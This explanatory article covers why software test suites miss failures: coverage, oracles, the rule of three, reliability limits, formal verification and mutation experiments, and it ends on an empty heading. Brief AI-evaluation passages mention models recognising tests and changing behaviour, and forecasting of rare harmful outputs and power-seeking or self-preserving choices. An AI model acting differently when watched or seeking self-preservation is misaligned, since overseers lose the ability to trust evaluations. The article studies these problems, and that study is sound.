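# Why standard test suites can miss critical failures that intensive final testing reveals

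## What test suites, release gates and final testing are

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing what it does with what it should do. A test suite is a fixed set of these checks that developers rerun after each change to a product. Passing the suite is usually a condition of release, but some products that pass still fail in use. An escaped defect is one that gets through all testing before release and is discovered afterwards. A critical failure is one harmful enough that it should have stopped the release. Many companies therefore test the finished product again before it ships, more intensively and with other methods. How much this extra testing can add depends on how defects get past the earlier tests.

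### From a code change to a release

The smallest tests are unit tests, which check one function or module alone. *Testing Overview*, Bender's chapter on testing practice at Google, gives the example of a calculator test that subtracts 5 from 2 and checks that the answer is −3. Integration tests check that several parts work together. System tests, also called end-to-end tests, run the whole product much as a user would. Unit tests deliberately leave out much of the system. Where the code needs a database or a remote server, the engineer usually uses a test double, a simple stand-in with prepared answers, so that the test runs fast and gives the same result every time.

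Tannenbaum's *Continuous Integration* follows a change through Google's system. Before the change goes in, an automatic run covers only fast and reliable tests, usually those for the project the engineer changed. Running every test would take too much working time. Even a full run could miss failures, because two changes to different files can each pass alone but break a test together, which happens at Google most days. Once the change is in, a second automatic run builds the code and applies all the relevant tests, and a version that passes is called "green". The system uses green versions to assemble a release candidate, the package that may go to users, including its settings. The candidate then moves through a series of test environments for larger automated tests and often some manual testing. It may go first to a small share of live traffic, which is called a canary release.

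A release gate is a rule for deciding from test results whether to proceed or stop at any of these points. People administer the gates and can let a candidate through with a known failure.

All of this is routine testing, which means running the standard suite, mostly to confirm behaviour that someone has already thought of. It does a lot of good. Bender recounts that at one point in 2005, more than 80% of releases of the server behind Google Search contained bugs that affected users and forced a rollback. The team then required tests with every new change and ran them continuously. Within a year, the number of emergency releases fell by half, even though the project was taking in more changes than ever.

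Engineers write larger tests because small ones resemble real use poorly. In *Larger Testing*, Graves defines fidelity as the degree to which a test reflects the real behaviour of the system. High fidelity takes a lot of resources. Even the modest social network Graves describes, with six servers and three databases, has 14 connections between its parts. Each new part multiplies the paths through the system, so no suite of end-to-end tests can cover them all.

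### Final testing and intensive testing

Final testing is an intensive examination of the complete product shortly before release, meant to find failures nobody has listed. It includes long end-to-end runs under realistic conditions. In exploratory testing, people try new ways through the product and look for anything odd, instead of repeating a script. Google sometimes does this in a "bug bash", a meeting where engineers, managers and anyone else who knows the product try to break it. Fuzzing automates the search by running the program on very many generated inputs and checking for failures. In adversarial testing, a person or program searches for inputs that make the system fail, and adapts to what it finds.

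The definition combines two properties that often occur separately. "Intensive" describes effort and method, while "final" describes timing. Testing can be late without using a new method. Tannenbaum recommends running a comprehensive suite on the release candidate even when the same tests have just passed on the same code, partly to check that nothing went wrong in packaging. Late testing can also be minimal, as when Google runs only a small set of tests for an emergency release. Intensive methods can also be used early. DORA, a research programme on how organisations deliver software, advises teams to do exploratory and acceptance testing throughout development. When a campaign just before release finds a serious defect, it may therefore be because of the method rather than the timing, and the same method might have found the defect months earlier.

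### The chain from fault to detection

Take a function that works out an average:

```
average(total, count):
    return total / count
```

A developer writes one test for a function that divides a total by a count. The test checks that a total of 10 and a count of 2 give 5. It runs every line of the function and passes, but the function still fails when the count is 0.

Engineers use three terms for what goes wrong here. In *Detecting Faults vs. Revealing Failures*, Ayad, AlBlwi and Mili place a fault in the source code, an error in the program's state while it runs, and a failure in its behaviour, when the output for some input violates the specification. The fault in the averaging function is that it doesn't handle zero. The error arises when the division has no valid result. The user sees the failure, which may be a crash or, in many languages when the numbers are decimals, the value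 "infinity" without a crash.

For a test to expose a fault, four things must happen in order. *Faults, Errors, Failures* (Praphamontripong, 2026), taught at the University of Virginia, calls them reachability, infection, propagation and revealability. They apply to the averaging function as follows.

1. The test must reach the fault. Any call to the function does, including the one with a count of 2.
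2. It must trigger the fault, putting the program into a wrong state. A count of 2 does not, because 10 divided by 2 really is 5. Only a count of 0 will do.
3. The error must carry through to an output. If the surrounding code discards the average whenever the list is empty, no wrong figure ever comes out and the error stays masked.
4. Someone or something must notice. A test that calls the function with 0 and never looks at what comes back will pass wherever the language returns infinity.

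The third step is the least intuitive. In Praphamontripong's example, a function is meant to count the zeros in a list, but its loop starts at the second item. It correctly returns 1 for the list 4, 6, 0 but wrongly returns 0 for the list 0, 4, 6. Both tests run the faulty statement and put the program into a wrong state, since the loop starts in the wrong place either way, but only the second list produces a wrong answer.

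A test detects failures through its oracle, which is whatever decides whether the result is right. In the averaging test the oracle is the expected value, 5, but sometimes only a human can judge. Groce, Alipour and Gopinath (2014), in *Coverage and Its Discontents*, point out that an oracle can be trivial to build for crashes but very hard to build for full correctness. They suggest that the easiest way to check a file system is to compare it with another one that works.

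An oracle also needs a standard to apply, and the standard may not cover the case at hand. For example, a specification may not state what the average of an empty list should be. Ayad and colleagues distinguish two notions of correctness that lead a tester to opposite conclusions when a program stops on a division by zero. Under total correctness, the program must deliver a proper result for every input the specification covers, so it has failed. Under partial correctness, it must be correct only for inputs on which it finishes normally, so the tester concludes that the input was badly chosen and picks another. A test with a count of 0 can drop out of a suite this way even when nobody is careless. In *Dependability and its Threats*, Avizienis, Laprie and Randell count it as a service failure when a system follows its specification but the specification did not adequately describe what the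 system was for.

### What coverage counts

Coverage is the share of items of a given kind that the tests exercise. Statement coverage counts the program's statements, and branch coverage counts the possible outcomes of its decisions. Groce and colleagues point out that such measures are useful even when every test passes, which is when it is hardest to tell a weak suite from a sound program. Experiments have disagreed on whether high coverage predicts that a suite will find faults.

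Aviation uses a stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), for its most critical software. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains it with the rule "A or B". For example, an alarm should sound if the pressure is low (A) or the temperature is high (B). MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. In the table, TF means that A is true and B is false. The rows for statement coverage and for all combinations, and the "not both" case, are additions to the tutorial's comparison.

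| Measure | Tests that satisfy it for "A or B" | Wrong rules that still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | TF | "A" alone; "always" |
| Branch coverage | TF, FF | "A" alone |
| Condition/decision coverage | TT, FF | "A" alone; "B" alone; "A and B" |
| MC/DC | TF, FT, FF | "A or B, but not both" |
| All combinations | TT, TF, FT, FF | none |

Even MC/DC could miss an alarm that stays silent when both conditions hold. Testing every combination would catch it, but the number of tests doubles with each added condition. Hayhurst and colleagues cite airborne software that has a single decision with more than 36 conditions. Testing every combination of 36 independent inputs would take about 69 billion tests, or nearly 22 years at 100 tests a second, while MC/DC can need as few as 37 tests. DO-178B, the guidance that American regulators then relied on to approve airborne software, required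 statement coverage for the three most critical levels of software, added branch coverage for the top two, and added MC/DC only for the top level.

None of these measures reveals the defect in the averaging function. The function contains no decisions, so its single test scores 100% on all of them. The defect is a missing check for zero, and coverage tools measure only code that exists. Hayhurst and colleagues note more generally that tests written from the code cannot reveal an unimplemented requirement. Under the aviation guidance, engineers therefore write tests from the requirements and then use coverage to find code those tests did not run.

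### The counterparts in AI evaluation

AI developers use a similar process under other names. The nearest thing to a test suite is a static eval, a fixed set of tasks with fixed scoring. Developers use static evals to compare models or to detect regressions, which are things an earlier version did better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists them alongside monitoring and adversarial auditing. The oracle is an answer key where the task has one, and otherwise a human rater or a second model. The essay *Alignment is not solved* describes a method in which an auditing agent tries to make the model misbehave and a separate judge model scores what happened, which is adversarial testing with an automated oracle. The essay calls this measure very imperfect but still the best available. A trial among a company's own staff can serve as a canary release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in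 an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports one in which the company saw failures that its existing evaluations had missed.

Evaluators learn almost nothing from counting the lines of code a test runs, because a language model's behaviour lies in its numerical weights and almost any prompt runs the same lines. They can count kinds of task or kinds of harm instead, but someone has to list these first. OpenAI acknowledges, in its work on simulating deployment, that a new evaluation requires knowing in advance which harm to measure. A model may also respond differently to the same prompt on different runs, so a test result is often a rate, whereas conventional software would simply pass.

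### Five ways a defect passes

A defect can get past testing in five ways, and one escaped defect may involve several of them.

An *unreached input* is one that would expose the fault but that no test supplies. The count of 0 is an example, because the suite ran the faulty line but never with that value. According to Graves, this happens because engineers can write unit tests only for behaviour and inputs they anticipate, and most problems that users find are ones nobody anticipated. Fuzzing and exploratory testing search for these inputs directly.

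With an *unchecked result*, the test triggers the failure but the oracle does not detect it. Bender warns that executing a line is different from verifying that it worked. Some checks are shallow by design. Graves describes automatic probes of Google's live search page that confirm a result came back but do not examine its contents. A wrong expectation hides failures just as a missing one does. If one engineer writes both the code and its test, the same misreading of the requirement can go into both, and the test will then pass. Adding more inputs does not solve the problem. A fuzzer that checks only for crashes could send the averaging function a count of 0, receive "infinity", and report no failure.

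*Test-suite overfitting* occurs when a product passes the tests used to shape it but fails other tests of the same requirements. A function that divides every total by 2, whatever the count, passes the one test of the averaging function, as does a function that always returns 5. Few programmers would write either by accident, but a process that keeps adjusting code until the visible tests pass could well produce one. The usual safeguard is a set of held-out tests, which the organisers hide from whoever builds the product and use only to judge it. Both functions would fail a held-out test with a total of 9 and a count of 3.

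A *mismatch between test and use* arises when test conditions differ from real ones in a way that hides a defect. For example, a test's stand-in for a customer database may always return at least one order, while the real database returns none on a new customer's first day. Stand-ins also become outdated when the real component changes and nobody tells the engineer who wrote them. Some defects appear only at thousands or millions of requests a second, far more than a unit test can generate. For AI models, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, note that the prompts in traditional evaluations can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable as tests. Recognisable prompts can lead to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour.

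The remaining way is *a test that was never run or was waived*. A check existed or would have been easy to add, but somebody skipped it, disabled it or overrode its result. There is often a good reason for this. Tannenbaum explains that large end-to-end tests break so often, frequently because of faults in the tests themselves, that teams need a way to disable them temporarily so that a release can go ahead. He warns that a neglected suite can accumulate disabled tests. Graves adds that engineers often skip the larger tests when making company-wide changes, because each team runs its tests differently. A failure missed in this way is poor evidence for intensive final testing, since an ordinary check might have caught it. For example, Google had a global outage in 2013 after it sent out a faulty, untested network configuration.

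## What a clean test run can and cannot prove

A test run is clean when every test in it passes. A clean run is evidence that the product works. The strength of that evidence depends on how many tests the developers ran and how they chose them, and it can be calculated with elementary probability.

### The chance of missing a rare failure

Suppose a product fails on a fraction p of its uses, and a tester picks each test at random from the same mix of inputs that users will supply. One test passes with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, the chance that all n of them pass is

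```
(1 − p)^n
```

If a failure occurs once in 100,000 uses, a thousand tests will all pass with probability 0.99999^1000, or about 99%, so the tester will almost certainly miss it. Even 10,000 tests would all pass about 90% of the time. After release, ten million uses would produce about 100 failures.

In practice the tester doesn't know p and has to reason backwards from the clean run. The usual method is to find the values of p that would make a clean run surprising. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than that, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after n clean tests, the tester has 95% confidence that p is below 3/n. (This is not quite a 95% chance that the product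 is that reliable, which would also depend on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.)

| Clean tests | Failure rate the tester can rule out, at 95% confidence | Failures in ten million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 30,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

A thousand clean tests can't distinguish a perfect product from one that will fail 30,000 times in ten million uses. If a test fails and the developers repair the code, they have a new program, so strictly speaking the count of clean tests restarts from zero.

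### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, that they come from the same mix of inputs as real use, and that the oracle detects every failure. Real test suites often break all three assumptions.

Near-copies of a test add very little evidence. If a suite of 300,000 tests consists of 3,000 cases with 100 variants each, and the variants of a case always pass or fail together, the tester has effectively run 3,000 tests. A clean run then rules out failure rates above 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. Tests are harder to count for programs that keep data between uses, because one test can affect the next. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, suggest treating a whole sequence of inputs, starting from a reset, as a single test, so a long session of a thousand inputs would count as one test.

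Frankl and colleagues call the mix of inputs in real use the operational profile. They acknowledge that a full profile is usually far too detailed to obtain and that even a crude one takes considerable effort. A wrong profile can make the bound meaningless. If users of the averaging function supply an empty list once in every 1,000 uses and the tests never do, the real failure rate is still 1 in 1,000 after a million clean tests. If a tester instead concentrates on difficult inputs, a product that passes every test may be more reliable than the formula suggests.

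If an oracle detects only a tenth of the failures, each test is a tenth as likely to expose one, so 300,000 clean tests rule out only a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 100,000. A clean run provides no evidence against failures that the oracle can't detect. Bertolino and Strigini observe in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* that testers often form beliefs about future reliability from a finite series of results in an arbitrary way.

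### Why testing cannot establish ultra-high reliability

Some software has to be so reliable that demonstrating it by testing would take longer than anyone could wait, even if every assumption held. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, worked this out for systems such as flight controls in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Such systems must typically have a failure chance between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion over a mission of one to ten hours.

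A system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions runs for an average of ten billion hours between failures. A tester running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies the wait would still be 114 years, and Butler and Finelli note that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten. By the rule of three, ruling out a higher failure rate would take three billion missions without a failure, or about 3.4 million years on one copy.

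Reliability growth models are meant to avoid the wait. Testers record how the failure rate falls as developers remove bugs, then extend the trend to later versions. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one of its programs, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. A system that handles ten inputs a second would need a rate of about 3 in a quadrillion to meet the one-in-a-billion target. On the fitted trend, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that rate, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, the time to find the last bug would range from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

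Engineers can also have several teams write the same program separately and use the majority output. If two versions each fail independently on 1 in 100,000 uses, they fail together on only 1 in 10 billion. But Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can confirm independence at rates this low, and different programmers may well mishandle the same difficult input.

One exception is a system that receives an input only once a day, where testers can run each input in a tenth of a second. They could demonstrate the same reliability for it in about 1.3 years. This doesn't help with flight controls, which take ten or more inputs every second.

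Most products have much easier targets. If testers know the operational profile and have a good oracle, they can rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with 300,000 automated tests, which take 50 minutes at 100 a second. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest reliability claims are scientifically justified. Ashmore (2014) is more optimistic in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, arguing that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. He warns that where measurement is possible, developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

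### Testing every input

A tester who tries every possible input doesn't have to worry about sampling, but this is rarely feasible. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, about 18 billion billion. At a billion tests a second, running them all would take about 585 years. Adding a third 32-bit number would multiply that time by about four billion.

Testing every input is possible when the input is small and the program keeps no memory of earlier uses. A function of one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion inputs, which take about four seconds to test at a billion tests a second, or 72 minutes at a million. A function of two 8-bit numbers has only 65,536. The tester still needs a way to check every output, such as a slower version of the function that is known to be right. For larger systems, testers can cover every combination of a few settings at a time, which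 works to the extent that real failures depend on only a few conditions at once.

Testing each small part exhaustively does not show how the parts behave together. It also covers only the inputs the tester has defined. If a failure depends on timing or on what is already in a database, the tester has to count those as inputs too, and there are again too many cases to test.

### Sampling by use and searching for faults

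Testers who can't try every input can either sample from the operational profile, which is the mix of inputs expected in normal use, or choose inputs they think are likely to fail. In intensive final testing, the second approach can raise the chance that each test finds a failure, which running more tests of the same kind cannot do. Suppose a failure occurs on 1 in 100,000 uses but on 1 in 500 of the inputs that an experienced tester would try. A thousand tests sampled from normal use would miss it about 99% of the time, compared with about 14% for a thousand of the tester's chosen inputs.

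However, finding more failures does not always produce a more reliable product. Frankl and colleagues compared the two approaches by the failure rate that remains after testing and repair. In their model, each repair removes a "failure region", a set of inputs that one change to the program fixes. Let q be the chance that a random use falls in a region and d the chance that a directed test does. After T tests, the failure rate that the region can be expected to contribute is

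```
q × (1 − q)^T    with tests drawn from normal use
q × (1 − d)^T    with directed tests
```

With only one region, directed testing gives the better product whenever d is larger than q. If directed tests take more resources to run, the gain in d has to make up for running fewer of them.

When a program has many failure regions, how much testing improves it depends on which ones the testers find. Frankl and colleagues describe a "debugger's nightmare", in which testers keep finding and fixing failures that users would almost never meet while a common one stays in the program. The team appears to be making progress, but the product hardly improves.

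In one worked example, a program has 20 failure regions. One causes a failure on 1 in 1,000 uses, and each of the other 19 causes one on 1 in 10,000 uses. The directed testers spread their tests evenly over 20 parts of the input space. Each test in the large region's part has a 5% chance of finding that region, but each test in a small region's part has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it.

| Tests run | Expected failures per 10,000 uses, directed testing | Expected failures per 10,000 uses, sampling by use |
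|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 29 |
| 400 | 22.6 | 25.0 |
| 1,318 | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| 10,000 | 19 | 7 |

Directed testing leads at first because it removes the large region sooner. Sampling by use overtakes it after about 1,318 tests because it keeps finding small regions that the directed testers' methods almost never reach. The testers can't predict when this will happen, because it depends on faults they haven't found yet.

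Even testers with good intuition about faults may not make a program much more reliable. In another example, the program starts with a failure rate of 1.5% and has one large failure region and five small ones. Directed testers run six tests. Each test aimed at a small region has a 50% chance of hitting it, hundreds of times the chance for a test sampled by use. The directed testers find at least one failure 97% of the time, compared with 9% for six tests sampled by use. But they have only a 4% chance of bringing the failure rate down to 1%, slightly worse than the 6% for sampling by use.

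Frankl and colleagues chose these numbers to show what can happen, not to represent typical programs. They assume that the oracle is perfect, every repair works, and different testers would repair the same failure in the same way. They also rank failures only by frequency, which is a serious limitation for critical failures because a defect that destroys a rocket once in 100,000 launches matters more than a misspelled menu that everyone sees. They suggest applying the analysis separately to failures of a given severity. For severe and very rare failures, sampling by use has almost no chance of success, and only directed search offers any hope.

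A clean run of directed tests shows only that this search found no failures. It cannot show how reliable the product will be in use, because the tester chose the inputs by judgement instead of drawing them from the operational profile. Some researchers have tried to estimate how much a fuzzing campaign has missed from what it has found, but a reliable failure rate for real use still requires tests that resemble real use.

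### Forecasting rare failures of language models

AI developers face an extreme version of the sampling problem. An evaluation may contain a few hundred or a few thousand prompts, while users of a popular model send billions a day. But a model's answers vary between runs, which gives evaluators extra information.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this variation to predict failures that have not yet occurred in testing. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, whose models they tested. They start from a prompt's "elicitation probability", the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000. A test that samples one answer would almost always record this prompt as safe, just as it would a prompt that the model always refuses.

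The overall risk comes mainly from the prompts with the highest probabilities, and a larger collection of prompts will usually contain a worse one. Jones and colleagues found that the highest values grow in a regular way with the size of the collection, and their method extends this pattern:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each prompt in the evaluation.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p). This stretches out the differences between very small probabilities.
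3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each one against the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line through these points and extend it to the much smaller fractions that matter in deployment, such as the top 1 in 100,000.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, justifies the straight line. For many distributions, the tail approaches a Gumbel distribution, which gives a straight line on this plot. Suppose the worst of 10 prompts typically succeeds 1 time in a million (10^6) and the worst of 1,000 succeeds 1 time in 1,000 (10^3). A hundredfold increase in prompts has halved the exponent, from 6 to 3. Another hundredfold increase should halve it again, to 1.5, so the worst of 100,000 prompts would succeed about 1 time in 32.

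Jones and colleagues use the same line to estimate the probability of at least one failure across a whole deployment. They apply the earlier formula with a different p for each prompt, which gives one minus the product of all the (1 − p) terms. They found that this probability could be high even when no single prompt was likely to produce a failure.

The main experiment covered requests for dangerous information about 10 chemical and 9 biological subjects. The researchers had a model generate 100,000 prompts for each subject, then used small subsets to predict the results for much larger ones. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the single worst prompt, 72% of forecasts across all the sizes they tried were that close. Some misses were large enough to bring the average error for the worst prompt to 1.7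 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. A simpler method that fitted a standard bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test, they sampled full answers and checked them for a key word. In 75% of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted when the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. They also forecast fairly accurately whether a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving options, though only on artificial multiple-choice questions.

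The method assumes that the evaluation prompts come from the same source as the prompts in deployment. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their behaviour or attackers adapt to the model's refusals. A new style of attack could have a much higher success rate than anything on the fitted line. The forecasts also rest on only ten points, so an unlucky sample can tilt the line, and a small evaluation may include none of the most extreme prompts. The largest deployments in the experiments were at most a thousand times the size of the evaluation. Forecasting from a thousand prompts to a billion would extend the line by a factor of a million, and the experiments did not test whether it stays straight that far.

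### The case for proof and its limits

All these methods leave some inputs untested. Formal verification is meant to cover those inputs too. Developers write a precise specification of what the code must do, then prove mathematically that the code meets it for every permitted input. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step of the proof.

Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues argue in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* that better tests can never do the job of a proof. A program could pass any finite test suite and still fail on an input the suite leaves out. Adding that input would still leave others untested. They cite the binary search in Java's standard library, which found the midpoint of a range by adding its two ends and dividing by two. For very large arrays, the sum was too big for the number format, and the result was wrong. The bug lasted nearly a decade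 because no test used inputs that large.

No algorithm can decide for every program whether it is correct, or even whether it will finish. Amrollahi and colleagues point out that a proof avoids this obstacle because it needs to cover only one program, and the checker just verifies an argument that someone else has found.

Amrollahi and colleagues also examined six bugs in open-source Python projects whose own test suites had passed the faulty code. One function was supposed to produce rearrangements of a list in which no item stays in its original place, but it compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the list instead of the list itself. The results were right whenever the list was already in order. Given the list 1, 0, however, it accepted 1, 0 as a valid answer, although nothing had moved. A specification of one short rule was enough to expose the bug. But the researchers wrote their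 specifications from reports of the known bugs and selected the six clearest of about twenty attempts. Someone writing a specification before the bug was known might have left out the rule that exposed it.

Proofs are also hard to produce. In the same work, the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote small programs for 189 tasks in one collection and 153 in another, then made up to 50 attempts to prove each program correct. It proved 29 programs in the first collection and only one in the second. Another 113 programs in the first and 59 in the second passed their tests, but the model could not prove them correct or incorrect. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most of these are probably correct, so the figures reflect the model's difficulty in writing proofs, not the number of bugs the tests missed.

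The main objection to relying on proof is that a proof guarantees only what the specification states, and only if its assumptions are true. A specification can be too weak. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that the rule for rearrangements would also accept a function that rejects every candidate. The proof may also assume that a network delivers each message once, or that the checking software works.

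Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for such errors in three verified research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each one coordinates several servers that hold copies of the same data. In more than eight months of reading code and testing, they found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
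| Connecting code between the verified part and its surroundings | 11 | Verdi's server crashed when a client's request arrived in pieces, because the code expected to read it all at once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could report an incorrect program as verified if a signal interrupted it |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not guarantee that servers carry out each request exactly once |

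The researchers searched specifically for protocol bugs and found none in the protocols that developers had proved correct, but they found many on record in mature systems without such proofs. This is good evidence that the proofs worked within their scope, although three research prototypes are a small sample and the search may have missed some bugs. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, posted to a system-safety mailing list, Derek Jones (2017) objected that the fair comparison is with systems that developers had checked by other techniques. In his view, software buyers need to know which technique gives the most reliable product for the same resources, and the study did not measure that.

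The bugs in the connecting code resemble defects that ordinary tests miss because test conditions differ from actual use. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network service, but its servers exchanged updates over one that can lose or duplicate messages. When a message arrived twice, a server could apply an old update over a newer one, and a user could then see a reply without the request it answered. Simple tests that drop and repeat messages can reveal this. Fonseca and colleagues built testing tools for the boundaries between verified and unverified code, which typically amount to a few hundred lines, and the tools detected 13 of the 16 bugs. That rate probably overstates how well the tools would find new bugs, since the researchers designed them around bugs they had already found.

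## Experiments on coverage and on what tests check

Few products are proven correct, so developers usually judge a test suite by its coverage. Coverage is easy to measure but, as the averaging function showed, a suite can score 100% and still miss a failure. To find out how often this happens in real programs, researchers plant faults and count how many each suite detects.

### How researchers plant faults

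Most of these experiments share a design that Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, describe in four steps:

1. Create many faulty versions of a program.
2. Assemble many test suites by drawing tests from a large pool, until each suite reaches a chosen size or a chosen level of coverage.
3. Measure the coverage of each suite, or its size if step 2 fixed the coverage.
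4. Count the share of faulty versions that each suite detects.

Researchers can plant faults by hand or reintroduce old bugs, but they usually use mutation testing. A tool makes one small change to the program, such as altering a constant, reversing a condition or deleting a call. The changed program is called a mutant, and a suite "kills" it if at least one test fails. The mutation score is the share of mutants the suite kills.

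In the averaging function, a mutant that multiplies instead of dividing returns 20 for a total of 10 and a count of 2, so the existing test kills it. A mutant that always divides by 2 survives, which reveals a weakness in the test that the coverage score didn't show. Like coverage, though, mutation testing can't reveal the missing check for zero.

Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can kill them. If a loop counts up from 0 in steps of one and stops when the counter equals 10, changing the stopping condition to "10 or more" makes no difference. No algorithm can identify all of these equivalent mutants, and checking them by hand is slow. Researchers who compare parts of a suite therefore often assume that any mutant the whole suite fails to kill is equivalent.

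### Coverage and the number of tests

Inozemtseva and Holmes applied this design to five open-source Java programs of about 80,000 to 724,000 lines, including a compiler, a database and the date library Joda Time. They drew random suites of 3, 10, 30, 100 tests and so on from the developers' tests for each program, with 1,000 suites of each size and 31,000 in total. A mutation tool generated between 9,552 and 50,302 mutants per program.

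Suites with higher coverage generally killed more mutants. The researchers measured the relationship with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. When they analyzed suites of all sizes together, tau ranged from 0.79 to 0.95 across the five programs.

However, a suite of 1,000 tests usually runs more code than a suite of 10 and also kills more mutants, so coverage and detection would rise together even if coverage had no value of its own. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites with the same number of tests, the correlation always fell. For Joda Time it dropped from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, a library that handles Microsoft documents, it dropped from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. They describe the remaining correlation as low to moderate and advise against using a coverage figure as a quality target.

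Part of the remaining correlation exists because a suite cannot kill a mutant in code it never runs. The researchers therefore also calculated a score that counts only the mutants in code the suite did run. When suite size was held fixed, coverage generally had a low correlation with this score.

Stricter measures of coverage were no more informative, since statement coverage, decision coverage and a close relative of MC/DC ranked the suites in almost the same order. Inozemtseva and Holmes suggest that the MC/DC requirement in aviation may therefore add expense without adding quality. Their evidence is indirect, because the aviation rule demands complete coverage and their random suites rarely reached very high coverage. Some earlier experiments had found that higher coverage helps only near the top of the range. They reply that a benefit starting at 90% is of no use to most developers, who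 never reach that level, though the developers of the database SQLite do.

Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014), in *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers*, reached a more favourable conclusion about coverage. They argue that developers usually have one suite and want to know whether it needs more work, and seldom choose between many suites for one program. They therefore compared projects, with one suite for each, starting from 1,254 Java projects on GitHub. According to Inozemtseva and Holmes, only 729 of these had any tests, and the analysis covered about 200 suites. Across projects, suites with higher coverage killed a larger share of mutants, and statement coverage, the simplest measure, was the best predictor. The pattern held for the projects' own tests and for tests that a tool generated.

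Adding suite size to the statistical model did not improve its predictions, but Inozemtseva and Holmes doubt that this rules out an effect of size. Size and coverage rise together, so a model that already includes coverage may improve little when size is added, even if size is the real cause.

The findings of the two teams are compatible. Some projects test almost none of their code and others nearly all of it, and a suite that runs 10% of a program can't kill many of its mutants. Random suites of the same size from the same project probably differ much less in coverage, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Coverage can therefore distinguish a poorly tested project from a well-tested one without showing which of two similar suites is better.

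Holding suite size fixed is also open to objection. Ahmed, Gopinath and colleagues point out in *Can Testedness be Effectively Measured?* that random subsets of a suite may not resemble the suites people write. Developers also normally have to add tests to cover more code. If better coverage detects more faults partly because it requires more tests, controlling for size also removes some of the effect of coverage.

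Andrews, Briand and colleagues, in *Using Mutation Analysis for Assessing and Comparing Testing Coverage Criteria*, did find that coverage has a benefit beyond suite size. In one medium-sized industrial program, suites built for coverage detected more faults than random suites with the same number of tests, by up to about 30 percentage points. Detection was still rising significantly as coverage approached 100%, and very high coverage mattered most for the faults that were hardest to detect. This is encouraging for critical software, but it comes from a single program.

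### How well mutants represent real faults

These results are useful only if suites that kill mutants also detect real faults. Andrews and colleagues could check this because their program came with a record of faults found in system testing and in operation. A suite's mutation score was a good predictor of the share of these faults it detected. In an earlier study, the team found that faults planted by hand were harder to detect than real ones. Ahmed and colleagues warn against generalising from that finding, because the researchers who planted those faults had discarded 168 as too easy or too hard and kept only 130.

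Ahmed and colleagues also describe a larger experiment by Just and colleagues, who used 357 real faults from five projects. Adding tests that detected real faults to a suite raised the mutation score in 73% of cases, branch coverage in 50% and statement coverage in only 30%. In the other 70%, the suite detected another real fault without running any new statements.

However, mutants do not perfectly match real faults. In 27% of the cases, the improvement left the mutation score unchanged. A mutant usually contains one small change, whereas a study of 296 errors in the typesetting program TeX classed only 21% as simple. Researchers defend the method with evidence that suites that detect many simple faults also detect many complex ones. A mutation score also counts every mutant equally, so it is a poor guide to whether a suite would detect the few faults that could cause a critical failure.

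### Running code without checking it

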